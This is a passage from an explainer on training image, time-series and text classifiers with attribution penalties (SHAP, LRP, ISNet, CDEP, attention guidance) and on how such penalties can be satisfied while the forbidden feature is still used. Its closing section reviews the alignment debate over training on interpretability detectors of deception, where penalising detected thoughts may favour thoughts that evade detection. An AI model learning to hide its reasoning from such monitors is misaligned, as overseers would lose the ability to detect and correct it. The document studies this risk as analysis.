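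Raising β made the attributions more accurate and barely changed the AUC until β passed about 200, when training began to fail. A larger β also slowed convergence. The number of coalitions sampled per example mattered much less, and even one was enough for effective training.

ViaSHAP's attributions depend on a single reference input. When the researchers instead used the interventional form with 128 background examples, the AUC fell on 13 of 14 datasets. The attributions also became unreliable. On Adult, an income dataset, their cosine similarity with the true values fell from 0.981 to 0.448. This limits the method, since many SHAP users prefer background data to one arbitrary reference.

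The clearest benefit is faster explanations after training. Explaining 1,000 predictions on Adult took 57 seconds with KernelSHAP and 0.003 seconds with ViaSHAP. On another dataset, KernelSHAP needed about 12 hours and ViaSHAP again took a few thousandths of a second. These experiments made attributions accurate and fast, but they didn't train the network to avoid particular features.

### A Shapley penalty on a noisy sensor

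*Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar Shapley loss to sensor readings and other data that change over time. Its method, ShapTST, trains a transformer to produce predictions and Shapley values as separate outputs. During pretraining, it masks random time steps, random features or both, and trains the network to predict from what remains.

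The table shows the AUC of two transformers, each with and without ShapTST, on four datasets. TST is a general-purpose time-series model, and ViTST is a newer, stronger model.

| Dataset | TST | TST with ShapTST | ViTST | ViTST with ShapTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | 0.922 | 0.949 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Eye state from brain signals | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| Gas sensors | 0.939 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
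| Machine maintenance | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.917 |

The weaker model improved on every dataset, and the stronger one barely changed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the extra pretraining. Learning from masked inputs often helps networks even without Shapley values, and these comparisons don't separate that effect from any effect of the Shapley values. These results have no error bars either. The explanations scored about as well for faithfulness as those of TimeSHAP, a sampling method for time series, and took 21% to 29% as long to produce.

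Another experiment comes close to suppressing a forbidden feature. In the activity data, readings from two ankle sensors help the network recognise cycling. The researchers added random noise to one feature derived from these sensors and penalised the network for giving that feature a Shapley value far from zero. The penalised network's accuracy was much more stable than an unpenalised network's under strong noise, but slightly lower under weak noise, as one would expect of a model that makes less use of an informative feature.

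The penalty acts on the network's own estimate of the Shapley value, so a low estimate alone would be weak evidence that the network had stopped using the feature. Stable accuracy when the feature becomes noisy is better evidence, because it measures the network's behaviour. However, the experiment covers only one feature in one dataset and compares the penalty only with doing nothing. Someone who distrusts a sensor can delete its readings instead, although this is not possible for a shortcut that occupies different pixels in every photograph.

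## What has training on relevance heatmaps achieved?

Masks can handle shortcuts whose position varies between images, because each training image can have its own mask. ISNet (Implicit Segmentation Neural Network) combines such masks with LRP to train a classifier to ignore everything outside the relevant region, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) introduced ISNet in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* and compared it with other methods for reducing the background's influence on a classifier.

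### How ISNet trains a classifier

ISNet can use almost any image classifier and changes only its training. Each training step works on a batch of images:

1. Run the classifier on the images.
2. For each image, compute one LRP heatmap per class, starting from that class's logit.
3. Use the image's mask to find the background in each heatmap, and compute a heatmap loss from the relevance there.
4. Combine the two losses: (1 − P) × classification loss + P × heatmap loss.
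5. Update the weights by gradient descent on this total, which requires differentiating through the heatmaps.

The heatmaps use LRP-ε with ε = 0.01, except in the first layer, where the zᴮ rule gave better accuracy in preliminary tests.

Segmentation networks can produce the masks, so nobody has to draw them by hand. For the X-rays, Bassi and colleagues used a network that an earlier study had trained to outline lungs. For dog photographs, a general-purpose segmentation network turned existing bounding boxes into outlines.

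The heatmap loss has two parts. The background part takes absolute values, so positive and negative relevance count equally, and divides them by the foreground average. It then averages the background values, giving more weight to the largest, to get r. With the usual settings, the loss is ln(1 + r). In the pneumonia model, LRP-0 gives (1, 1, ½), so r is ½ and the loss is 0.41. Halving all the model's weights would halve every relevance but leave r unchanged, so the network can't reduce this loss by making its whole heatmap fainter.

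Because large values get extra weight, even a small shortcut, such as a small metal marker, has a noticeable effect on the loss. A setting d controls how quickly the weights fall, from d = 0, which counts only the largest value, to d = 1, which gives a plain average. With d = 0.999, the 1,000 background pixels with the largest values get 63% of the weight, even if the background has 40,000 pixels.

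The foreground part of the loss keeps total foreground relevance within a range typical of an ordinary classifier. Without it, the network could produce heatmaps that are zero everywhere or make the foreground relevance extremely large.

With the task loss (w − ½)² from earlier, a squared penalty never brings the marker's weight w to exactly zero, but the logarithm also can. If the penalty is ln(1 + w) and the foreground relevance is fixed at 1, w is zero whenever P is at least ½.

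After training, the classifier runs without masks or heatmaps because the penalty has already changed its weights. The usual alternative, segment-then-classify, runs two networks on every image, one to erase the background and one to classify what is left. On the same graphics card, ISNet processed 353 images per second and the two-network version processed 207.

### Why the winning class's heatmap is not enough

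Suppose a network has one logit for pneumonia and one for healthy, and both are 1 without the marker. The marker lowers the healthy logit by ½ and leaves the pneumonia logit unchanged. This raises the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 62%, but the marker has zero relevance in the heatmap for pneumonia. It appears only in the heatmap for healthy, with a relevance of −½. If training penalised only the heatmap of the winning class, a network could use the shortcut through the other logits instead. ISNet therefore penalises the heatmaps of all classes.

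As a result, training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes. In the follow-up study, Faster ISNet, Bassi and colleagues estimated that training the original ISNet for 200 passes through 13,932 images on one graphics card would take about 26 hours with two classes, 100 hours with ten, and 440 days with 1,000.

### Three faster versions

Faster ISNet comes in three versions, called Dual, Selective and Stochastic. Their training time doesn't depend on the number of classes.

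The Dual version starts LRP from all logits at once and produces a joint heatmap, in which relevance from different logits can cancel. For example, if the marker adds ½ to the pneumonia logit and subtracts ½ from the healthy logit, its relevance in the joint heatmap is ½ − ½ = 0, although the marker widens the gap between the logits by 1. The Dual version therefore also penalises a second joint heatmap, which uses the z⁺ rule to count only positive contributions. The table shows how the two heatmaps work together.

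| Stage | Effect on pneumonia logit | Effect on healthy logit | Relevance in joint LRP-ε map (ε near 0) | Relevance in joint z⁺ map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | +½ | −½ | 0 | ½ |
| Positive effect removed | 0 | −½ | −½ | 0 |
| Both effects removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The z⁺ map exposes the positive effect. Once training has removed that effect, nothing cancels the negative one, and the LRP-ε map exposes it.

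This argument works when the marker feeds directly into the logits, but it can fail in deeper networks. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = ReLU(u − ½·v), where u comes from the lungs, v comes from the marker, and both equal 1. The network subtracts h from the pneumonia logit and adds it to the healthy logit. In the LRP-ε map, the relevance of h is −½ + ½ = 0, so none reaches the marker. The marker also gets no relevance in the z⁺ map, because the weight on v is negative. Yet removing the marker would lower the pneumonia logit by ½ and raise the healthy logit by ½. The second heatmap doesn't rule out such a solution, though the Dual version's test results below show no sign that training produced one.

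The Selective version needs only one heatmap per image. It explains the log-odds of a class, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of a logit, as in the LRP variant described earlier. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so the marker's opposite effects add up to a relevance of size 1 instead of cancelling. Bassi and colleagues choose the class with the lowest logit, whose probability is rarely near 50% when there are many classes. At 50%, the log-odds are zero and the heatmap tends to be faint.

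The Stochastic version explains one randomly chosen logit per image. It picks the highest logit half of the time and otherwise picks one of the others with equal probability. If it picked all logits with equal probability, it would explain the highest one on fewer than 1% of images in a task with 120 classes. A shortcut that raises the logit of a rare class would then rarely affect the loss.

The Selective and Stochastic versions would take about 16 hours for the 200 passes and the Dual version about 43, regardless of the number of classes. An ordinary classifier would take less than two hours. Even the fastest versions would therefore take about ten times as long as ordinary training, much more than the 2.5 times expected from the earlier count of passes. This is probably partly because computing heatmaps uses memory, which leaves room for fewer images in each batch.

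### Tests with planted shortcuts

Bassi and colleagues tested the faster versions on two datasets with planted shortcuts. In MNIST, they turned one pixel in the top row white, and its position revealed the digit. In Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds, they printed a number identifying the breed in the top left corner. They tested each network on images with the same shortcut, with no shortcut, and with a shortcut that indicated the wrong class.

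The table gives accuracy for MNIST and AUC for the dogs. The last column gives the average F1 over the three classes in a test on COVID-19 X-rays, which had no planted shortcut.

| Training method | MNIST, same shortcut | MNIST, misleading shortcut | Dogs, same shortcut | Dogs, misleading shortcut | X-rays from new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.124 | 1.000 | 0.454 | 0.546 |
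| Input-gradient penalty | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.465 | 0.550 |
| Input times gradient, ISNet's loss | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.323 |
| Segment-then-classify | – | – | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Original ISNet | 0.985 | 0.985 | – | – | 0.773 |
| Dual ISNet | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.715 |
| Selective ISNet | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.770 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.731 |

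The ISNet versions scored almost exactly the same whether the shortcut was helpful or misleading, which is strong evidence that they did not rely on it. On MNIST, they also came close to the score of a classifier trained without the shortcut, 0.985. Bassi and colleagues didn't train the original ISNet on the dog images because it would have taken about two months.

In the dog experiment, an ordinary classifier trained and tested on photographs without planted numbers reached an AUC of only 0.809, well below the Dual ISNet's 0.905. Ignoring the numbers can't explain this gap, because the ordinary classifier's photographs had none. The masks also show the network where the dog is, which probably helps a lot when there are only about 80 training photographs per breed. Segment-then-classify, which uses the same masks, did about as well as the Dual ISNet.

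The Selective and Stochastic versions at first did worse than segment-then-classify. Bassi and colleagues then also applied the heatmap loss to the relevance at several intermediate layers, using masks resized to fit. This raised the Selective version's AUC to 0.900 and the Stochastic version's to 0.885, but didn't help the Dual version.

The original study planted triangles, squares and circles in the backgrounds of three datasets as shortcuts. The clearest results came from chest X-rays, where ISNet's average F1 was 0.775 whether the shortcut was the same as in training, absent or misleading. The ordinary classifier scored 0.775, 0.434 and 0.195 in those three tests. On photographs of three dog breeds, ISNet was equally unaffected but scored only about 0.55. An ordinary classifier trained without the shapes did no better (0.556), so the low score reflects a hard task with few photographs.

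Artificial shortcuts also help researchers choose P, the counterpart of λ. Bassi and colleagues add an artificial shortcut to the training images and choose the settings that work best on validation images without it. This lets them tune the penalty when they have no data from another source. The method assumes that settings which suppress the artificial shortcut also suppress the real one, which may not be true if the real one is subtler.

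### COVID-19 X-rays from new hospitals

The test on COVID-19 X-rays is closer to real use. The training data contained 4,644 X-rays for each of three classes: COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy. All the COVID-19 images came from a hospital in Brescia, Italy, and the rest came from Stanford's hospital in California. Any feature that distinguished the two hospitals' images therefore also helped to predict COVID-19. The test images came from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

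The ordinary classifier misclassified 608 of the 1,295 pneumonia images as COVID-19, while the original ISNet made this error on only four. ISNet did less well on healthy patients, classifying 157 of 370 as having pneumonia. Its F1 score for that class was slightly lower than segment-then-classify's (0.555 against 0.571), but its average F1 over the three classes was much higher.

This is good evidence that ISNet relies less on the background, but weaker evidence that it recognises disease. Each class in the test set also comes from different sources: COVID-19 from Spain, pneumonia from the NIH in Maryland, and healthy patients from another Maryland programme and a hospital in Shenzhen, China. A network could score higher by using differences between sources if they resemble those in the training data. The masks also can't remove shortcuts inside the lungs, such as differences in contrast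 between scanners.

Segment-then-classify also removes the background but scored only 0.645. Bassi and colleagues suggest that its classifier uses the outline of the erased area, which can itself be a shortcut. The gap might also mean that ISNet's loss helps in ways unrelated to the background. Dropping the segmentation network after training on segmented images would save time, but it lowers the average F1 to 0.217.

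A test on tuberculosis had similar results. On new images from the training sources, the ordinary classifier had a higher average F1 than ISNet (above 0.985 against 0.974), so a developer who tested only on those images would have chosen the ordinary classifier. On images from other sources, ISNet scored 0.738, the input-gradient penalty 0.663, segment-then-classify 0.576 and the ordinary classifier 0.566.

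The original study's uncertainty intervals for these tests come from the test images and don't include variation between training runs. The evidence also comes largely from one team. The follow-up study, Faster ISNet, is not an independent test, because two of its three researchers had created the original method and the team trained the competing networks itself.

### Why LRP-ε, and not input times gradient?

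LRP-0 equals input times gradient in ReLU networks, so the only major differences between ISNet and the input-times-gradient version of the original study are ε and, in the first layer, the zᴮ rule. Bassi and colleagues argue that ε makes training stable because it reduces the noise in the heatmaps of deep networks. The loss then reflects more clearly which weights carry information from the background.

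The results fit this explanation. Input times gradient did as well as LRP-ε with a 19-layer network on the three dog breeds. With a 121-layer network on X-rays with planted shapes, input times gradient had an average F1 of 0.542 when tested with the same shortcut and 0.417 with a misleading one. ISNet's average was 0.775 in both tests. But the dataset changed along with the depth, so the experiments don't separate their effects. Training networks of different depths on the same images would be a better test.

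The input-gradient penalty had another problem on the 120 dog breeds. According to Bassi and colleagues, the network reduced the penalty by shrinking its input gradients everywhere instead of relying more on the dogs. ISNet's loss avoids this because it compares the background with the foreground. Part of ISNet's advantage over this penalty may therefore come from the form of the loss rather than from LRP.

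The choice of LRP rule also matters. In preliminary experiments, Bassi and colleagues failed to make networks resist background shortcuts with LRP-γ or the αβ rule. They think this is because those rules neglect negative evidence or lack support from deep Taylor decomposition. The first reason is more convincing, since the link between deep Taylor decomposition and the LRP rules is disputed.

### Earlier and related penalties

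Earlier work had optimised LRP explanations to improve a classifier, although Bassi and colleagues wrote that they could find none. In *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification*, Šefčík and Benesova (2021) trained a small network this way to tell low-grade from high-grade brain tumours on MRI scans. They cite an even earlier method that used LRP during training to help networks learn new kinds of image from a few examples.

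Their ordinary network was right 72% of the time, but explanations showed that it relied heavily on areas outside the tumour. They therefore divided the cross-entropy by the share of positive relevance that fell on the tumour:

loss = cross-entropy / tumour share

With this loss, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%. The average tumour share rose from 0.26 to 0.36 for low-grade tumours and from 0.22 to 0.36 for high-grade ones. Squaring the tumour share in the formula raised these averages further, to 0.43 and 0.61, but accuracy fell back to 72%, so a higher tumour share didn't always mean better predictions. The results have no error bars, so the seven-point gain could partly be chance.

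Dividing the losses, unlike adding them, makes the penalty almost disappear for images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, even when it relies on a shortcut. For example, at a cross-entropy of 0.01, raising the tumour share from 0.2 to 1 lowers the loss only from 0.05 to 0.01. The method also starts LRP only from the correct class, so it can miss a shortcut that works by lowering the other logit.

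*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) applies training on relevance maps to vision transformers, a type of image network that needs different LRP rules.

CDEP, the rival to expected gradients mentioned earlier, computes a score similar to relevance but works forward through the network. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) choose a group of features, such as the pixels of a sticking plaster, and split every layer's output into a part from the group and a part from everything else. The group's importance is its part of the last layer's output. In the pneumonia model, the split is ½ from the marker and 1 from everything else. The loss penalises the difference between the group's importance and a target, usually zero.

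Because this calculation uses a forward pass, training needs only ordinary backpropagation and little extra memory. CDEP can also penalise the importance of individual pixels without penalising the importance of combinations of pixels. This discourages a network from using colour, which a single pixel can reveal, and encourages it to use shape.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers found the patches automatically by their colour and penalised the importance the model assigned to them. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured on images without patches.

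| Training method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP did best, but leaving out the patched images achieved about half the gain. The poor result for the input-gradient penalty may understate how well it can work, because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings. No malignant lesion in the dataset has a patch beside it, so the data can't show how often each network makes the most dangerous mistake, which is to call a malignant lesion benign because of a patch.

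A later comparison, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), didn't reproduce CDEP's advantage. On Decoy MNIST, CDEP raised accuracy from 78.9% to 97.1%, but the input-gradient penalty raised it to 98.8%. On skin lesions without patches, accuracy was 88.4% with ordinary training, 88.1% with the input-gradient penalty and 87.9% with CDEP. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one reported AUCs instead of accuracies, but the input-gradient penalty did no serious harm this time.

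## Can a model satisfy the penalty and still use the forbidden feature?

Yes, because the loss measures only the model's outputs and attributions on the training examples. A model that gets both right there has a low loss whatever it does on other inputs. In Bassi and colleagues' test on 120 dog breeds, for example, the network with an input-gradient penalty still relied on the planted numbers.

The three models below are arithmetic examples. They show what a penalty on gradients, SHAP, LIME or LRP can miss, but not how often training produces such models. Each model outputs a score, and a score above 0.5 means pneumonia.

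### Zero slope at every training value

Suppose the marker's brightness t is 1 on every training X-ray with pneumonia and 0 on every other one, and the model computes

f(t) = 3t² − 2t³

Suppose a model's output is 3t² − 2t³, where t is the forbidden marker and equals 0 or 1 in every training example. The slope is 6t(1 − t), which is zero at both values, so a penalty on the input gradient is exactly zero on the whole training set. But the output still rises from 0 to 1 as t does, and it depends only on the marker.

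SHAP and LIME detect this model's use of the marker because they replace the marker's value instead of changing it slightly. With t = 0 as the reference input, both give the marker an attribution of 1 at t = 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, since it averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 1.

A ReLU network can do the same thing with two hidden units:

ReLU(2t − ½) − ReLU(2t − 1½)

This function is 0 up to t = ¼, rises to 1 at t = ¾ and stays there. The marker's LRP-0 relevance, like its gradient, is zero at both training values. Applying the z⁺ rule to the hidden units reveals that the model uses the marker. At t = 1, the first unit passes a relevance of 1.5 to the marker and the second passes −0.5, for a total of 1.

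Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, using an input-gradient penalty with the vertical coordinate as the forbidden feature. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical beside every training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved in the gaps between them, so the prediction still depended on the forbidden coordinate. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the weights straightened the boundary, consistent with their theorem that gradient penalties work globally only on sufficiently smooth models.

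More varied training data also help. If the one-feature model above had zero slope at every brightness from 0 to 1, its output could not depend on the marker within that range.

### Contributions that cancel

Let c be a real sign of pneumonia and s the marker. In the training data they always occur together, so the only training inputs are (0, 0), with a target of 0, and (1, 1), with a target of 1. The model's outputs are:

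| | No marker (s = 0) | Marker (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No sign (c = 0) | 0 | −0.6 |
| Sign (c = 1) | 0.4 | 1 |

The model fits both training examples exactly. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding the marker first changes the output from 0 to −0.6, and adding it second changes the output from 0.4 to 1. The average of −0.6 and 0.6 is 0, so the marker's SHAP value is 0 and the real sign's is 1. At (0, 0), the input equals the reference and every attribution is 0. A penalty on the marker's SHAP value is therefore zero on all the training data. But a patient who has the sign and no marker gets a score of 0.4, and the model misses the pneumonia.

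The choice of 0.6 is arbitrary. For any number d, a model that outputs 1 − d when only the sign is present and −d when only the marker is present has zero loss on both terms. The model we want has d = 0, and once d exceeds ½, the model misses every patient with pneumonia whose X-ray has no marker. The loss does not steer gradient descent toward any particular value of d.

Using both training inputs as background data doesn't help, because the two effects also cancel when (1, 1) is the reference for (0, 0). A background example with the sign but no marker would expose the problem, because the marker alone would then account for the rise from 0.4 to 1. Sampling noise would also help, because the squared estimate from a single random order is always 0.36.

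LIME around (1, 1) also gives the marker a coefficient of 0 if all four copies have equal weight. With a = ½, the change of 0.6 counts twice as much as the change of −0.6, so the coefficient is (0.6 − ½ · 0.6)/1.5 = 0.2. As the kernel narrows, the coefficient approaches 0.6, the drop from removing only the marker.

For gradients and LRP we need a formula, and this one gives the right outputs for all four combinations:

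0.4c − 0.6s + 1.2 · ReLU(c + s − 1)

At (1, 1), the input gradient and LRP-0 both give the marker −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6, so both show that the model uses it. The z⁺ rule does not show this, because it splits the hidden unit's relevance of 1.2 equally between the two features. The marker then gets −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, the same as its SHAP value.

### A marker that counts when it is absent

Suppose the marker appears on every healthy X-ray and on none with pneumonia, and the model computes ReLU(1 − s). The output is 1 without the marker and 0 with it. As in the either-or model, LRP-0 gives the marker no relevance in either case, because the marker's value is zero at s = 0 and the hidden unit is off at s = 1. LRP-ε, LRP-γ and z⁺ also give it no relevance, for the same reason.

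The zᴮ rule detects this model's dependence on the marker. With bounds of 0 and 1 and a weight of −1, it measures the marker from 1 instead of 0, so the marker gets the whole relevance of 1 at s = 0. This is a practical reason to use zᴮ in the first layer, as Bassi and colleagues do in ISNet. SHAP and LIME also show the dependence, with an attribution of −1 to the marker at s = 1, and the input gradient is −1 at s = 0.

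### Which method catches which model

The table gives the largest absolute attribution that the marker receives on any training input. The reference input is all zeros, and the first row uses the ReLU version of the model. The last column gives the change in output caused by removing the marker from an image.

| Model | Input gradient | SHAP | LIME, equal weights | LIME, a = ½ | LRP-0 | Effect of removing the marker |
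|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero slope | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancelling contributions | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Counts when absent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LIME with a = ½ catches all three models, but it catches the second only because that model was built to defeat SHAP. If the marker alone gave −1.2 instead of −0.6, LIME with a = ½ would give the marker a coefficient of 0, while its SHAP value would be −0.3. With two features, penalising LIME's coefficients at two kernel widths prevents a model from using the marker undetected. The marker then has only two possible effects on the output, one with the sign present and one without it, and two different weighted averages of them can both be zero only if each effect is zero. With 20 features, the marker has more than half a million such effects, so both averages can be zero even when the marker changes the output.

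With LRP-ε, a network can also lower the penalty by rescaling its weights, which shrinks the marker's relevance without changing the function it computes. ISNet uses LRP-ε, but its scores stayed steady when shortcuts were misleading, which is good evidence that its training did not lower the penalty this way.

### Plausible attention, unchanged reliance

Ferreira and colleagues studied how often real training goes wrong in this way. They trained classifiers to label film reviews positive or negative, using 6,920 sentences in which the words that justify the label were marked. The explanation loss pushed the attributions from one method, the guided one, towards the marked words. They then applied other, non-guided methods to the same classifiers. These methods should also attribute more to the marked words if the classifiers really relied on them more.

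The three guided methods compared were top-layer attention, which uses only the attention weights of the network's last layer, and attention rollout and input times gradient, which both cover the whole network. The best non-guided method was DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution to the intermediate values through every layer. One version continues through the classification head, which turns those values into a prediction. ALTI, another non-guided method, tracks the words through the attention blocks.

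The table gives averages over 15 training runs with different random seeds. Plausibility is the AUC for separating marked from unmarked words by their attributions, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column is the average F1 score on four other sets of reviews: two of films, one of films and television programmes sold on Amazon, and one of businesses on Yelp.

| Training | Guided method, before → after | DecompX with head | ALTI | F1, same dataset | F1, other datasets |
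|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 58.5 | 59.0 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Attention, weighted sum | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 | 64.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, weighted sum | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Input times gradient, weighted sum | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 | 61.7 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Attention, constrained | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 | 68.3 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, constrained | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 | 87.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
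| Input times gradient, constrained | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 | 74.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

With the usual weighted sum, the plausibility of top-layer attention more than doubled, while that of ALTI rose a little and that of DecompX with the classification head did not change. Ferreira and colleagues also compared the attention weights layer by layer and found that only the top layer had changed. Even when they trained on the explanation loss alone, DecompX fell to 52.0, while top-layer attention reached 89.0.

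The likely reason is that earlier layers have already mixed information from the whole sentence into each position, so attention in the last layer doesn't refer to the original words. A network can therefore attend to the position of "wonderful" and still base its prediction on other words. Rollout multiplies the attention weights of all layers together, so satisfying its loss requires changes throughout the network.

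The weighted sum had little effect on the two methods that cover the whole network, because λ was too small to bring their explanation losses near the minimum. Using a constraint fixed this. With constrained rollout, every non-guided method gave more plausible explanations, including input times gradient, whose plausibility rose from 50.7 to 67.6. But the F1 score fell by about three points on the original dataset and by two on the others.

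Results on the other datasets make it hard to attribute any improvement to the marked words. Attention guidance with a weighted sum had the highest average F1, although DecompX showed no greater reliance on the marked words. The two kinds of training that did increase that reliance had the lowest F1. Much of the gain from attention guidance came from fewer bad runs. On one of the film datasets, for example, the average rose from 91.0 to 93.1 and the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. In their summary, Ferreira and colleagues also list constrained attention guidance as an improvement on new data, but its average F1 was lower than ordinary training's on three of the four datasets.

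The researchers then looked for a way to pick the classifiers that would do best on new data. Neither F1 nor plausibility on the original dataset predicted F1 on new data. Plausibility on the new data didn't predict it either, on the two datasets where they could measure plausibility. One of those had only 50 Yelp reviews, which a language model annotated and the researchers corrected.

### What carries over to SHAP, LIME and LRP

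None of these classifiers was trained using SHAP, LIME or LRP, so the study is indirect evidence about those methods. The failure of top-layer attention shouldn't transfer directly, because all three methods relate the output to the original input features rather than to one layer's intermediate values.

Input times gradient is the closest method to LRP because of its link to LRP-0, although the match is looser in transformers. When it was constrained, its own plausibility rose by 31 points, while plausibility rose by 3 points under DecompX with the head and 16 under ALTI. Equal gains aren't expected because the methods have different scales, but when rollout was constrained, its own plausibility rose by 61 points, with gains of 18 under DecompX and 29 under ALTI. An attribution that covers the whole network can apparently still improve much more than the reliance it is supposed to measure.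 Being "global" is therefore necessary for a good guided method but probably not sufficient, and the hand-made models above suggest the same for SHAP and LIME.

We can learn less about shortcuts from the loss of accuracy. To match their target, the classifiers had to neglect unmarked words, many of which were probably useful evidence about the review. A penalty that forbids only a metal marker lets the model use the rest of the image, so it lowers accuracy on new data only if the marker is informative there too, or if the penalty damages other parts of the network.

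The study also covers only one task and one pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks would give similar results. This is plausible for top-layer attention, where the cause is structural, but the exact trade-off between plausibility and accuracy could easily differ.

### Why a guided method is a poor check

Before a model is trained on its attributions, they are useful evidence, because models that rely on the marker usually give it a large attribution. Suppose 50 of 100 such networks use the marker, and an attribution method flags 45 of those 50 and none of the others. Of the 55 networks that pass, 5 use the marker, or 9%. Training on the attribution breaks the link between a model's reliance on the marker and the size of the marker's attribution.

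Now imagine that we train all 100 with a penalty on this attribution until every network passes, and that 30 of the 50 offenders really stop using the marker. The penalty has done a lot of good, since only 20 networks use the marker instead of 50. But all 100 pass, so passing no longer distinguishes the good ones, and 20% of the networks that pass use the marker. If a non-guided method can still expose 15 of the remaining 20, then 85 networks pass both tests and only 5 of them, or 6%, use the marker. (All of these numbers are invented.)

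A model trained with a penalty can still be checked reliably, provided that the check is kept out of training and fails in different situations from the method the penalty uses. The second condition is harder to meet. DecompX and rollout both follow information through the attention layers, so a rise in both could in principle reflect a flaw they share. In Ferreira and colleagues' constrained rollout runs, input times gradient, which works quite differently, also rose and accuracy fell, both of which make a real change in the network more likely.

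Choosing between trained networks can also make a check less reliable. Someone who trains 50 networks with different settings and keeps the one with the best DecompX score has also optimised for that score, though only weakly. They can use one non-guided method to help choose the settings, but should then use a second one to check the final network.

Changing the feature itself remains the best check for a known shortcut. In all three hand-made models, removing the marker reveals that the model depends on it. However, testing each feature alone would miss a model's dependence on two markers that can replace each other.

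### The wider dispute about training on interpretability

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have the same argument about a broader class of tools. These tools read a network's intermediate values to detect things like deception or false claims. Researchers disagree about whether developers should use such readings in training or only to test the finished model.

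The objection to training on interpretability techniques goes back to 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that penalising the unwanted thoughts a detector finds favours partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but he defends research on it under narrow conditions. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), Satya Benson applies the objection to the company Goodfire, arguing that optimisation pressure eventually degrades any interpretability technique.

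The case in favour starts from the same worry that led Ross and colleagues to penalise gradients. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from 2026, points out that training on outputs alone gives no guarantee about the process that produces them. It accepts Yudkowsky's argument but notes that one method might still remove most of the misbehaviour and barely affect the detector, while another might do the reverse. This also seems to me to fit the attribution results, where the ratio between these two effects was very different for top-layer attention and constrained rollout.

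Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) makes the fullest case for such training, though the company develops these techniques and so has an interest in the answer. One of its principles is to avoid fighting gradient descent, because if the data strongly reward learning something, blocking one way of learning it will eventually fail. For an attribution penalty, this suggests that the outcome depends on whether the permitted features are good enough for the task. A simple gradient penalty worked on Decoy MNIST, where the digit was sufficient. The same penalty failed with 120 dog breeds and few photographs of each, where classifying from the permitted features was much harder.

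*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study, provides some direct evidence. It trained a language model to make fewer false claims, using rewards from probes, small classifiers that read a network's intermediate values. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model in training. The trained model, together with a system that flagged doubtful claims and chose the best of 32 corrections, made 58% fewer false claims than the original. Changes in the model's ordinary answers accounted for 10 of those 58 percentage points.

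Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose among corrections, once with readings from the frozen model and once with readings from the trained one, and the success rates were essentially the same. The probes could still rank corrections after serving as the reward, which counts against the claim that any training on a detector quickly ruins it. But the comparison used a single training run of 360 steps, and the researchers say that further optimisation might change the result. One outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers. The researchers audited its grades by hand, but a grader from another source would be a more independent check.

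Goodfire concedes that using interpretability in training is in tension with using it as an independent test. It suggests using tools that need little compute during training, where they have to run constantly, and saving slow, thorough ones for a single evaluation before release. This is the same division as the guided and non-guided split, and it has the same weakness. Goodfire notes that the most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent information, which limits how independent the test can be. It also calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical until somebody has tested them extensively.

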